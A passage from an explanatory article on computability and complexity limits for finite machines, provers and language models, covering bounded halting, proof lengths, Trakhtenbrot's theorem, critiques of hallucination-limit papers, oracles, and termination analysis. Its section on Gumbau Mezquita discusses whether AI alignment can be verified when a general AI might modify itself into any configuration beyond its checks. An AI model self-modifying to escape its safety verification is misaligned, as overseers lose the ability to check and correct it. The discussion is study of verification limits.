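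The same counting method works for a language model that can read only a fixed number of tokens at once, called its window. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats each text that fits into the window as a state, and each new token as a step to another state. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens, there are about T^K states. For GPT-3, the paper estimates about 10^9632 possible steps between states, compared with 5 × 10^11 tokens of training text. A vocabulary of 100,000 and a window of a million tokens would give 10^5,000,000 states. Most of these texts are gibberish, and *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) suggests counting only the b tokens that can sensibly follow at each point, which gives about T × b^(K−1) states. With b = 10, GPT-3 would still have about 10^2052.

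A language model that can reread only a limited amount of text has finitely many possible states. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model either ends its output or returns to an earlier state and repeats itself forever. If the software draws tokens at random and the token that ends the output always has some chance of being drawn, the output will almost certainly end, because that chance has a smallest value above zero across the finitely many states. Banerjee and colleagues' claim that no program can decide whether an output will end therefore requires a model that can reread a text of unlimited length.

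### Predicting a run can take as long as the run

A program can always decide whether another program halts within n steps by running it for n steps. The computer scientist John McCarthy (2006) described a finite version of Turing's theorem, under which no program can always give the right answer in far fewer than n steps. Like Turing's proof, the proof builds a program that does the opposite of what the deciding program predicts.

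1. Suppose a program B takes any program p, any input x and any number n, and always correctly answers whether p halts on x within n steps. Suppose also that B needs at most n/10 steps whenever p and x are short compared with n.
2. Write a new program D′. Given a text p, D′ asks B whether p halts on its own text within a million steps. If B answers "yes", D′ goes into an endless loop. If B answers "no", D′ stops at once.
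3. Run D′ on its own text. B answers within 100,000 steps, and D′ needs, say, another 1,000 to copy its text and act on the answer.
4. If B answers "yes", D′ never halts and B was wrong. If B answers "no", D′ halts after at most 101,000 steps, which is less than a million, and B was wrong again.

There is no contradiction if B takes more than a million steps. If B then answers "no", D′ still stops, but only after more than a million steps, so the answer is correct.

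For one particular n, a program could look up the answers in a table. D′ would have to contain that table, and the proof would fail only if the table were so long that D′ spent most of its million steps handling its own text. A fast predictor for a single n must therefore have a text comparable in length to n.

The bound applies only to a predictor that always answers. McCarthy notes that programs can examine themselves and find simple infinite loops or possible divisions by zero, and that Turing's and Gödel's results don't rule this out.

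In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used the same idea to prove the time hierarchy theorem, which is roughly that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. One example is the task of running a program of length n on its own text for n³ steps and returning the opposite of its answer. This can be done in slightly more than n³ steps but not in n², because a program that did it in n² steps would have to return the opposite of its own answer when given its own text. (If the program is too short for n³ to exceed the overhead, we can pad it with blank lines.) For Turing machines with several tapes, the theorem requires the longer time limit to be easy to compute and to exceed the shorter one by more than a logarithmic factor.

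Some decidable problems are therefore provably infeasible. The number 10^90 has 91 digits, so a short question can concern a run of 10^90 steps. Since a predictor sometimes needs nearly as many steps as the run it predicts, its running time can grow exponentially with the length of the question. This result does not depend on any unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve.

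Less is known about the time needed when the limit is on memory. The argument with D′ also shows that a predictor for all programs with n bits of memory needs roughly n bits itself, and the method with two copies needs little more than 2n. That method can take about 2^n steps. Nobody has proved that every method must sometimes be this slow, but most researchers believe that no method is fast in all cases.

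### How long must a proof be?

A finite prover can only find proofs that fit into its memory, so it cannot prove a statement whose shortest proof is too long, just as it cannot prove an independent one. For example, a consistent formal system F can prove, for any particular n, that it has no proof of a contradiction with n symbols or fewer. It can do this by checking every string of up to n symbols, but the length of the resulting proof grows exponentially with n.

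In 1979 Harvey Friedman showed that for some number ε > 0, F's shortest proof of this statement has at least n^ε symbols. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, sketches the argument:

1. Let A be the statement "A has no F-proof with m symbols or fewer", where m is much smaller than n. Gödel's coding makes this kind of self-reference possible.
2. If A had such a short proof, F could verify that proof and would thereby refute A. F would then prove both A and its negation. Since F is consistent, A has no short proof, so A is true.
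3. F can carry out this reasoning itself. Verifying a proof of m symbols takes at most about m^k symbols for some fixed k. If we choose m so that m^k is slightly less than n, the contradiction in step 2 has at most n symbols. F therefore has a short proof of "if F has no contradiction of up to n symbols, then A".
4. If F also had a short proof that it has no contradiction of up to n symbols, it would have a short proof of A, which is impossible.

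Pavel Pudlák proved in 1986 that many systems F, including Peano arithmetic and the set theory ZF, can prove that no proof of up to n symbols in F leads to a contradiction, using a number of symbols polynomial in n. We would normally prove a system consistent by showing that its axioms are true, that its rules preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is false. F cannot define truth for all its statements, but it can define truth for statements of up to n symbols, and a proof with n symbols contains only such statements. F can therefore use this argument to rule out short contradictions, though it cannot prove its consistency outright.

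A proof inside F does little to reassure anyone who doubts F. In *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, Pudlák (2016) focuses on whether a weaker system S can rule out contradictions in F of length up to n. He conjectures that for every S there is some F for which the length of S's proofs grows faster than any polynomial in n. A proof of this conjecture would also show that P ≠ NP, so it must be extremely difficult. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a sceptic who accepts only statements about numbers of feasible size. If the conjectured bounds hold for Peano arithmetic and the weaker system the sceptic trusts, any proof we could show them would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof, and the sceptic could reasonably keep looking for longer ones.

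A stronger system makes the proofs very short. If we add "F is consistent" to F as an axiom, we can prove the statement for n = 10^100 by substituting that number into the axiom. The length of the proof grows only with the number of digits in n. Pudlák observes that this implies Gödel's second theorem, because if F could prove its own consistency, it would have proofs shorter than Friedman's lower bound allows.

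Gödel had announced a more general result in 1936. First-order arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic, has variables only for numbers. Second-order arithmetic also has variables for sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic for sets of such sets, and so on. Gödel claimed that moving up a level shortens some proofs by more than any computable function can bound, with length measured in steps. He never published a proof. Buss gave the first publicly known one in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994).

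If we count symbols instead of steps, an easier proof by Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski works for any new axiom A that is independent of F.

1. For any statement B, the system F + A has a short proof of "A or B", because A is an axiom.
2. F by itself proves "A or B" exactly when F + not-A proves B.
3. Suppose a computable function told us how long F's shortest proof of a statement could be, given the length of a proof in F + A. We could then decide whether F proves "A or B" by checking all F-proofs up to that length.
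4. By step 2, we could then decide which statements F + not-A proves. This is impossible, because F + not-A is consistent and has enough arithmetic.

Adding an axiom can therefore help a finite prover even with statements that its old axioms already settle.

A computer can also decide whether a formula of first-order logic has a proof with at most n symbols. In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could do this. He said the time must grow at least in proportion to n, and thought it entirely possible that it grows no faster than n or n². He wrote that a machine that fast could replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms, and that if it found no proof for a large enough n, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem.

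Buss later proved Gödel's lower bound, using a formula which states that a given machine does not accept the formula itself within a certain number of steps. The bound is weak compared with the exponential time that blind search takes. If a method took only n² steps, P would equal NP, because searching for proofs of bounded length is one of the hardest problems in NP. Nobody has ruled out such a method, so the finite versions of Gödel's and Turing's arguments do not show that proof search must be slow.

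### Truth in all finite structures

In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot found an undecidable question about finite objects. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with some relations between them, such as a group of people and the relation "is taller than". For any one finite structure, a program can check whether a statement of first-order logic is true by going through the objects. He proved that no program can decide, for every statement, whether it is true in all finite structures. This holds even if the statements use only one relation between pairs of objects. If they can use only properties of single objects, such as "is red", the question is decidable.

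For any Turing machine M, we can write a statement that is true in a finite structure exactly when the structure describes a complete run of M. The objects stand for moments in time and positions on the tape, and the relations record the symbol at each position, the machine's state and where its head is. The statement requires the run to start correctly, follow M's instructions and end in a halting state. Such a finite structure exists if and only if M halts, so a program that could answer Trakhtenbrot's question would solve the halting problem.

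A search through larger and larger finite structures will find one that makes the statement true, if one exists. If none exists, the search goes on forever, and no computable function of the statement's length gives a size at which it can safely stop. Therefore, no formal system proves exactly the statements that are true in all finite structures.

Kirst and Larchey-Wendling (2021), in *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq*, checked the theorem with a proof assistant. They started from a puzzle that Emil Post invented, which is undecidable for the same reason as the halting problem. The puzzle provides a few kinds of tiles, each with one string on top and another below. The task is to line up tiles, using each kind any number of times, so that the top and bottom rows read the same. With the tiles 1/101, 10/00 and 011/11, the order 1/101, 011/11, 10/00, 011/11 gives 101110011 in both rows. Checking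 a given row is easy, but Kirst and Larchey-Wendling trace the undecidability to the search for a solution, which can be any length.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem to argue that finite hardware does not make AI safety verifiable. The argument is partly against a proposal by Melo and colleagues to build AI only from machines that are certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that safety is decidable for any fixed finite structure, but says it is undecidable whether a system is safe on all possible finite hardware. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a general AI would need this broader guarantee because it might modify itself and move to any configuration.

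A real system has limited memory, so it has finitely many configurations to check. Safety is therefore decidable for one computer, or for all computers below a given size. Trakhtenbrot's theorem matters to engineers who want a single proof that covers every size, for example that a communication protocol works for any number of computers. They can still find such proofs for particular protocols, but no program can settle every case.

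Even for a single structure, Gumbau Mezquita adds, the check may be infeasible in the worst case if the safety requirement is complicated enough. This relies on the unproved assumption that some problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory take more than a moderate amount of time. The limit concerns how long the check takes in the worst case, and doesn't establish how difficult it is for any particular system.

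### Does fixed computation per token limit language models?

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that doing a fixed amount of computation for each token puts a low limit on what language models can do. A transformer represents each token as a list of d numbers and compares every token with every other, so a prompt of N tokens takes on the order of N² × d operations, whatever the prompt is about. Sikka and Sikka measured one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which always used 109,243,372,873 operations on a prompt of 17 tokens. They conclude from the time hierarchy theorem that if a prompt contains a task of size n that takes n³ steps or more, with n smaller than N, the model or any agent built on it "will unavoidably hallucinate". They also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model did not carry out the task properly.

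Landymore's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* presented this as a hard limit on what AI agents can do. The argument is sound for a model that has to answer immediately with a single token, because such a model cannot always be right about problems that need more computation than it does for one token. The paper's broader claims do not follow.

One example in Sikka and Sikka's paper is multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications by the usual method. The prompt has to contain all 2n² entries of the matrices, so its length N is at least 2n², and N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. The task therefore stays below their limit. The time hierarchy theorem compares running time with the length of the whole input, but they measure the task by n, which can be much smaller.

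Sikka and Sikka also count the operations for only one token, although a model can produce many. In another of their examples, the model must list all strings of a given length. The list grows exponentially with that length, but so does the model's total computation, because it does a new round for each token. A model can also write out intermediate steps before it answers. They doubt that this helps, because each step is still limited to the same amount of computation. But a Turing machine does even less in each step, and it can carry out any computation by taking enough steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* supports this reply by showing that transformers can solve every problem solvable in polynomial time if they can write polynomially many intermediate tokens.

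*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) shows that a fixed transformer run only a constant number of times can do no better than the best shallow circuit, whatever its training. To do better, it must write tokens that build on one another, and the number of steps must grow with the input. A transformer can also take more steps in sequence by repeating some of its layers without writing anything down, as *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes.

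Not all such results matter at realistic sizes. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a theorem by Chen and colleagues about applying a series of functions, each to the result of the last. A transformer with L layers cannot do this in one pass if the product of its number of attention heads, their dimension and their precision is at most n^(1/2^(4L)), where n is the length of the prompt. For two layers and a product of only 1,000, the theorem requires a prompt of at least 10^768 tokens.

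Sikka and Sikka's other reason for doubt is that models can generate far fewer tokens than many tasks require. This is true of some tasks, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where moving a stack of k discs takes 2^k − 1 moves. Twenty discs take 1,048,575 moves, and each further disc roughly doubles the number. A model that wrote out every move would soon run out of tokens, but it could instead write a few lines of code and have a computer run them. The computer's operations would not count against the model's own limit. Sikka and Sikka acknowledge that composite systems can do more than a single model, but their theorem also covers agents, and many agents can run programs.

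They also claim that agents cannot in general check each other's work, because checking a task takes at least as much computation as doing it. Matrix multiplication is a counterexample. To check whether AB = C for n × n matrices, we can pick a random vector r of 0s and 1s and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing AB by the standard method takes n³, and it detects a wrong C at least half the time. Repeating the check twenty times, with a new random r each time, reduces the chance of missing an error to less than one in a million.

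Their own example is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which they say means comparing about 10^17 routes. A standard method stores the best way to visit each subset of the cities and needs only about 4 × 10^8 steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Each additional city still more than doubles the work, so this method also becomes impractical for large numbers of cities.

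### Short programs and unlimited runs

A finite computer can do nothing that a Turing machine cannot, so it cannot decide for every program whether the program would halt with unlimited memory. It can, however, store a program's text and search for a proof about it. For example, a laptop running the 25-state Turing machine that tests Goldbach's conjecture would eventually run out of memory, unless it found a counterexample first. Whether the laptop will stop is decidable, but mathematicians want to know whether a counterexample exists among all the even numbers. A finite computer could settle this by checking a finite proof, as Lean's kernel did for the theorem that every natural number is the sum of four squares.

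Such questions cannot all be made finite by calculating, from a program's length, how long it could run before halting. The forum post *computability and complexity* explains that the longest possible run is a Busy Beaver function, which no program can compute. No program can compute an upper limit for every length either, because those limits would also be enough to decide which programs halt.

The 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC set theory has two instructions per state. Each instruction takes about 10 bits to specify a symbol to write, a direction to move and the next state. The whole machine therefore fits into about 4,300 bits, which any phone can store. If ZFC is consistent, a computer with more memory could follow the machine's run for longer, but it would still need axioms beyond ZFC to prove that the run never ends.

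## Can a system escape by learning, retrieving or interacting?

Learning, retrieving and interacting do not by themselves free a system from these limits. If everything a system receives comes from other programs, the halting theorem applies to the system and those programs combined. Information that no program could produce might lift the limit, but we would need a reason to trust its source. A system that can revise its answers can eventually settle on the right answer to any halting question, but we cannot always tell when an answer is final.

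### Conversations instead of single inputs

A Turing machine's instructions never change, and in the halting problem it receives one finite input at the start and nothing afterwards. By contrast, *The Turing Machine Paradigm in Contemporary Computing*, by van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, describes personal computers that run almost without interruption from the day they are installed, while data stream in from keyboards, cameras and networks. Their owners replace software and hardware and carry the data over to the next machine. A language model that consults a search engine, talks to users and is regularly retrained also keeps receiving new input and changes over time.

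The computer scientist Peter Wegner argued in 1997 that interaction makes computers more powerful than Turing machines. One of his examples was driving home from work, since nobody can plan every movement of the steering wheel in advance. A Turing machine has its whole input on the tape when it starts, but an interactive machine can keep receiving new input from its surroundings as it runs. Wegner claimed that even a machine that only repeats its input has richer behaviour than any Turing machine. A person who knows nothing about chess can score one point out of two against two masters by playing them at the same time and copying each master's moves onto the other's board.

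In this example the masters choose all the moves, and a Turing machine could copy them. If a machine runs a program, it chooses each output by a computable rule from everything it has received so far. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2001), in *Beyond the Turing Limit*, therefore reject Wegner's claim that interaction alone is enough. Interaction lets a machine work on endless streams instead of finite strings, but the machine still responds to them in a computable way. Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, had already objected that Wegner's definition of computability differed from the classical one.

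Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation*, answer Wegner and Eberbach's later version of the argument. They imagine a user who teaches a computer by typing while a device records every keystroke on paper tape. At the end of the computer's working life, the tape is fed to an identical computer with the same initial program. The second computer goes through the same states and prints the same replies. They also show how to make an ordinary Turing machine keep its memory between tasks, by replacing each instruction to halt with one to return to the starting state and read more input, and leaving the working tape as it is.

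The replay shows that the computer's side required nothing more than a Turing machine, so any extra power must come from the user. It doesn't show that a program could have produced the user's side, because what the user typed depended on the computer's replies, and so the tape exists only after the conversation is over.

Cockshott and Michaelson concede that outside input makes a practical difference. If a computer starts with an empty disk and a start-up chip that holds 2^19 (524,288) bits, and it never receives input, the complexity of everything it writes, in Chaitin's sense, can hardly exceed the size of the chip, however large the disk is. With input from the world, it can fill the disk with information that no short program could generate.

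### Upgrades as advice

Although Wiedermann and van Leeuwen reject the claim about interaction, they argue that upgrades can take a system beyond Turing machines. They represent upgrades by an *advice function* f, which assigns a finite string f(t) to each time t. At time t, the machine may read any of the strings from f(1) to f(t). In their earlier paper, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann add two restrictions to keep the advice from supplying ready-made answers. The string f(t) must depend only on t, not on the machine's input, and its length must grow at most polynomially with t. They prove that a Turing machine with advice can compute exactly what a personal computer that its owner keeps upgrading can compute. The same holds for a network of such computers, even if computers join and leave.

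With suitable advice, a machine can decide whether any program halts on its own text:

1. For each n, consider all programs with n symbols that halt when run on their own text. Let f(n) be the text of the one that takes longest, which we can call N.
2. Given a program M with n symbols, the machine reads f(n) and runs M and N side by side, each on its own text.
3. If M halts no later than N, the answer is "halts". If N halts first, the answer is "runs forever", because no program of this length runs for longer than N and then halts.

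A single string of n symbols is enough advice for all programs of length n. For five-state Turing machines that start on a blank tape, for example, the advice would be the machine that holds the Busy Beaver record.

No program can compute this f for every n, since the three steps would then solve the halting problem without outside help. All the extra power comes from f, because a machine with a computable advice function could work out the advice for itself and would be no more powerful than an ordinary Turing machine.

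Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann let the upgrades follow any function of time, including non-computable ones, but they do not show that real upgrades do so. An owner's decisions can be unpredictable without containing the answers to halting questions. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann themselves say that their machines could not solve any particular undecidable problem, and their model can describe a system's evolution only after it has happened. Martin, Magnaudet and Conversy (2022), in *Modelling interactive computing systems*, go further and conclude from this work that some functions are effectively computable even though no Turing machine computes them. But an effective method is one that someone can carry out by following rules, and no set of mechanical rules yields the advice in step 1.

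### Where does the information come from?

Suppose first that everything a system receives comes from other programs, such as a search engine, another language model or an automated training process. One larger program can then simulate the system and all its sources, including the times at which their messages arrive. The halting theorem applies to this larger program, so we can construct a question it gets wrong by putting it in place of H in the program D from the first section. D must then contain the code of every source, which makes it longer than the version built for the original system alone.

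A program that rewrites itself is still a program. Wegner and Eberbach claimed that evolutionary algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions, are more powerful than Turing machines because the rules of selection can evolve too. Cockshott and Michaelson reply that a Turing machine can run programs that modify themselves, including their own stopping conditions. Whether anyone can certify such a system in advance is a separate question.

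Turing's theorem applies to each version of the system, because each version is a fixed program, but it does not limit what all the versions achieve together. Number all halting questions, and let version n look up the correct answers to the first n questions in a table and answer "halts" to the rest. Every version is an ordinary program that is wrong infinitely often, but for every n, version n and all later versions answer question n correctly. Similarly, we could add the true statements of arithmetic to Peano arithmetic one at a time. Each system in the series would be incomplete, but together they would prove every truth of arithmetic.

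No program can produce either of these series. If a program produced the versions with the tables, we could answer question n by generating version n and running it on that question. To show that a changing system is limited, we therefore have to consider how its versions are produced.

Real systems receive only a finite amount of information. In principle, a developer could have included all of it from the start, and the result would have been an ordinary program with the ordinary limits. A table of a million answers settles a million cases, but some information settles many more cases for its length. For example, there are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits. If we treat each string as a program, a number of at most 21 bits can record how many of them halt. Given this number, we could run all the programs side by side until that many had halted, and then conclude that the others never will. A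 new axiom can settle infinitely many statements. But the enlarged system is still a program or a formal system, so it still fails on some cases.

Later versions of a system may fail on different problems from the current one. A proof that the current version cannot settle a conjecture doesn't show that later versions can't, because an update might add an axiom that settles it.

A system may escape the limit on halting questions if the source is non-computable. In 1939 Turing introduced the oracle as "an unspecified means of solving number-theoretic problems" and said it "cannot be a machine". With an oracle for the halting problem, a machine can decide whether any ordinary program halts. But as Cockshott and Michaelson recall, Turing also showed that machines with an oracle cannot solve their own halting problem. The earlier proof still works if both H and D may consult the oracle, because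 D does the opposite of what H predicts.

A non-computable source can also be useless. An endless series of coin tosses is almost certainly a sequence that no program can produce, but the theorem of de Leeuw and colleagues, described in the second section, implies that a machine cannot use coin tosses to solve the halting problem. To be useful, a source must contain the right information, and someone must have a reason to believe that it does.

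Suppose someone offers us a box that answers halting questions. If it answers "halts", we can run the program and confirm this, but we have no general way to confirm "runs forever". Even if the box has answered a billion questions correctly, an ordinary program with a table of those answers would have done just as well. Testing alone can't show that the box will be right about all other programs, so we would need a theory of how it works.

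Cockshott and Michaelson consider two proposals for building machines that surpass Turing's. One is a computer whose first step takes a microsecond and whose later steps each take half as long as the one before, so that it completes infinitely many steps within two microseconds. After forty halvings, light could travel only about the width of an atom during a step, so signals could not travel between the computer's parts in time. The other proposal is to store a number with infinitely many digits as a physical quantity, such as the position of a slider. They calculate that quantum uncertainty limits a one-kilogram slider with a range of one metre to about 70 bits, and that each additional bit requires four times the mass. A hundred more bits would require about 10^60 kilograms, far more than all the matter in the observable universe.

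These calculations do not rule out every conceivable device, but nobody has found a physical source of this kind. A later section covers whether human mathematicians could be one.

### Is retrieval an oracle?

Many language models use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Wang, Shi and colleagues accept that a model on its own must hallucinate, for reasons that include the diagonal argument and the halting problem. But they treat the document collection as an oracle and claim that it provides an "absolute escape" from hallucination.

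They prove that, for some assignment of correct answers, every ordinary language model hallucinates while a model with an oracle makes no errors. The proof defines the correct answer to each question as whatever the oracle outputs. For each ordinary model, it includes a question about the model's own answer, and the oracle contradicts that answer. The model with the oracle repeats the oracle's output, so it is right by definition. If the oracle dated Neil Armstrong's moon landing to 1959, 1959 would be the correct answer.

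The theorem also cannot apply to an ordinary retrieval system. Wang and colleagues count any computable way of assigning probabilities to outputs as a language model. If a program could compute the oracle's answers, it would itself be an ordinary language model that makes no errors, which would contradict the first half of the theorem. The oracle must therefore be non-computable. Searching a finite collection of documents is computable, so the model and the search software together form one larger program.

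Wang and colleagues tested retrieval with a small model, Mistral-7B, on 1,000 questions about invented scientific facts, such as the properties of the fictional element aurorium. They compared retrieval with fine-tuning, which trains the facts into the model, and with a hybrid that starts with retrieval and then trains the model on facts that users often request.

| | Accuracy | Drop in accuracy on older general knowledge | Robustness score with 15 percent noise in the data |
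|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | about 98.6% | 0% | 76.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | about 81.0% | 12.4% | not applicable |
| Hybrid | about 96.5% | 1.1% | 92.3% |

Retrieval worked well, but it still gave about 14 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, and it did much worse when the documents contained errors. Real document collections can contain errors, and a model can misread a correct passage.

Wang and colleagues call continual learning a second escape, in which the model absorbs the oracle's knowledge. They show that this can save money: if a lookup costs one unit and a training update costs 300, the update breaks even after 300 requests for the same fact. In their experiment, the hybrid became cheaper than retrieval after about 287 queries. But this compares the cost of knowledge that both systems can obtain. As long as a program carries out the updates using data from computable sources,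 the series of models is still part of one larger program.

Retrieval and learning do help with another limit in the paper, a lack of information. A model cannot recite a page that it has not stored and cannot reconstruct, but it can if the software retrieves the page. Similarly, an accurate list of birthdays can remedy the birthday errors that Kalai and colleagues explained, because it supplies what the training data lacked. None of this requires a non-computable source.

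### Adding axioms in stages

A prover could also learn new axioms, for example by repeatedly adding the statement that its current axioms are consistent. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing studied what happens if this process continues even after infinitely many steps. His aim, quoted in the article *Alan Turing*, was to "avoid as far as possible the effects of Gödel's theorem".

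Let F₀ be Peano arithmetic, let F₁ be F₀ with the axiom "F₀ is consistent", let F₂ be F₁ with the axiom "F₁ is consistent", and so on. Together, these systems form a system called Fω, after Cantor's first infinite number. A program can list the axioms of Fω, so by Gödel's second theorem Fω cannot prove its own consistency. We can add the axiom "Fω is consistent" to get Fω+1, and continue from there.

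To state in arithmetic that Fω is consistent, we have to refer to a particular program that lists its axioms, and many programs produce the same list. Turing found that the choice of program matters. Here is a simplified version of his idea, using Goldbach's conjecture.

1. Write a program L that lists the axioms of F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. Before each axiom, L checks one more even number. If it ever finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes, it adds "0 = 1" to the list.
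2. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, L never adds "0 = 1", so it lists exactly the axioms of Fω.
3. Add the axiom "the axioms that L lists are consistent". If the conjecture is true, this gives a version of Fω+1.
4. Peano arithmetic can prove that if the conjecture is false, L lists "0 = 1", which makes its axioms inconsistent. With the new axiom, it follows that Goldbach's conjecture is true.

Turing proved that such a proof exists at stage ω + 1 for every true statement of the form "this program never halts". The result only appears to overcome Gödel's first theorem for these statements. As *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) explains, the proof makes no use of the consistency statements from the earlier stages. The conjecture is hidden in the description of the axioms, and we can't know that L lists the intended ones unless we already know that the conjecture is true.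 If it is false, step 3 produces an inconsistent system. Turing himself called his theorem "of no value", because a proof of Fermat's last theorem by this method would assume Fermat's last theorem.

Turing also considered stronger axioms, called reflection principles. For each statement A, they include the axiom "if F proves A, then A". He conjectured that adding such axioms in stages would be enough to prove every truth of arithmetic. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) recounts how Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962 but showed that it holds for a slightly stronger principle. For each property P of numbers, Feferman's principle adds the axiom "for every number x, if F proves P(x), then P(x)". F may prove each of P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on without proving that P holds for all numbers. If the next system can show that F proves all of these statements,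 the new axiom lets it conclude that P holds for all numbers.

Every true statement of arithmetic therefore has a proof along some path through these stages. Pakhomov and colleagues show that the paths can be surprisingly short. If there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, for example, some path proves it within ω + 1 rounds. So the number of rounds doesn't measure how difficult a statement is. The hard part is choosing the path, because the statement we want to prove can again be hidden in the descriptions of the axioms along it.

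Pakhomov and colleagues point out that no single computable path lets us prove every true statement that a program never halts. If one did, the axioms along it would form a consistent formal system that we could use to solve the halting problem. Feferman found that there are non-computable paths along which we could prove all truths of arithmetic, but according to Walsh, identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths themselves.

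Walsh describes a pattern among natural axiom systems, meaning those that mathematicians have proposed for reasons other than to hide a conjecture in the description of the axioms. Whenever we compare two of these systems, either they are equally strong or one is stronger, in the sense that its consistency implies the other's. Logicians can construct pairs of systems for which neither is true, but all known examples rely on self-reference or similar tricks. As natural systems of set theory get stronger, they also seem to agree about more statements of arithmetic, even when they contradict each other about sets.

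This agreement is some evidence for the arithmetical consequences of the stronger systems. However, nobody has precisely defined a natural system or proved that the pattern must continue. If developers extend a prover's axioms by a fixed computable rule, the extended prover still cannot prove or disprove some statements, as long as it remains consistent. If they choose new axioms by judgement, they need to justify each one with reasons that the existing axioms do not supply.

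### Programs that change their minds

Turing's theorem is about programs that stop and give a correct answer. In 1965 Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold studied trial-and-error programs, which may revise their answers any finite number of times. Such a program solves a problem if its answer to each question eventually becomes right and stays right, even if nothing shows when this has happened.

The halting problem is easy to solve in this sense. Given a program and an input, the guesser answers "never halts" and then runs the program on that input. If the program stops, the guesser changes its answer to "halts". The answer changes at most once, and the final answer is always right.

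For the record-holding five-state machine, the guesser answers "never halts" until the machine stops at step 47,176,870. It also answers "never halts" for Antihydra, a six-state machine that nobody knows to halt or run forever, and this may well be correct. But it gives the same answer for every program that is still running, so the answer adds nothing to what we can see from the run itself. No computable limit exists on how long we must wait before the answer becomes reliable, because such a limit would let us solve the halting problem in Turing's sense.

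Trial and error solves exactly the problems that an ordinary program could solve with an oracle for the halting problem. Another diagonal argument shows that trial and error cannot solve the problem of whether a program halts on all inputs.

1. Suppose some guesser always settles on the right answer to this question. Write a program E that, on input n, simulates the guesser's series of guesses about E itself.
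2. E halts on input n as soon as it finds a guess of "no" that comes after the nth guess.
3. If the guesser settles on "yes", there is a last "no" or none at all. For every large enough n, E then waits forever, so the correct answer is "no".
4. If the guesser settles on "no", E finds a late enough "no" for every n and halts on all inputs, so the correct answer is "yes".

A prover that may revise its axioms can get around Gödel's first theorem by trial and error. It lists all statements of arithmetic and goes through the list in rounds, taking more statements and searching longer for contradictions each time. In every round, it accepts each statement in turn, or its negation if the search has found that the statement contradicts Peano arithmetic together with the statements accepted before it. The decision about the first statement changes at most once. After that, the decision about the second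 changes at most once more, and so on down the list.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the final decisions form a complete and consistent extension of it. This does not contradict Gödel, because no program can list the final decisions without ever retracting one. But some of the final decisions may be false. If the first statement on the list is "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", the prover accepts it. Peano arithmetic cannot refute this statement, so the prover never finds a contradiction that would make it retract the statement.

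## Can undecidable questions about programs and AI systems still be answered?

Undecidable questions can often be answered in particular cases. No single program can answer such a question correctly in every case, but one that is allowed to return "unknown" can settle many of them. Programmers can do better by writing a program and its proof together, because they can avoid programs that are hard to analyse. Several papers argue from Rice's and Gödel's theorems that nobody can verify the safety of an AI system, but their valid results rule out only a perfect test for all possible systems. Engineers may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe if they design it with a proof in mind.

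### Proofs that a loop stops or runs forever

A termination analyser tries to determine whether a program halts on every input. Running the program cannot confirm that it does, because there are infinitely many inputs. The analyser therefore searches for a proof that the program always halts or that it sometimes runs forever, and returns "unknown" if it finds neither.

A proof of halting usually relies on a *ranking function*. This gives each state of the program a whole number that is never negative and that gets smaller with every pass through the loop. Take this loop, which starts with any two positive whole numbers a and b:

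> while a ≠ b: subtract the smaller number from the larger

Here a + b is a ranking function. Both numbers stay positive, and each pass lowers their sum by at least 1. The sum cannot fall forever, so the loop halts. For example, 12 and 18 become 12 and 6, then 6 and 6, and the sum falls from 30 to 18 to 12. This argument covers infinitely many inputs without the analyser having to try any of them. Some programs need ranks that include Cantor's infinite numbers, like those in the proof of Goodstein's theorem.

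To prove that a program can run forever, an analyser can look for a state that recurs:

> while n > 0: if n is even, halve it; otherwise add 3

If n starts at 1, it becomes 4, then 2, then 1 again. The loop is back in its first state, so it will repeat the same steps forever. A loop can also run forever without repeating a state, as "while n > 0: add 1" does if numbers can grow without limit. In that case the analyser looks for a set of states that the program can enter but never leave, such as all the positive values of n.

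Every loop that always halts has a ranking function, namely the number of passes remaining, but it can be hard to find one that we can prove decreases. No analyser that is always right can succeed for every program that always halts. If one could, we could use it to list all such programs, and a diagonal argument shows that no program can list them.

### Language models as termination analysers

Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, tested language models on 2,328 programs in the language C from a 2025 competition for verification tools. About two thirds of the programs halt on every input. The competition awards points as follows:

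| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "always halts" | +2 |
| Correct "can run forever", with a valid proof | +1 |
| Correct "can run forever", without a valid proof | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
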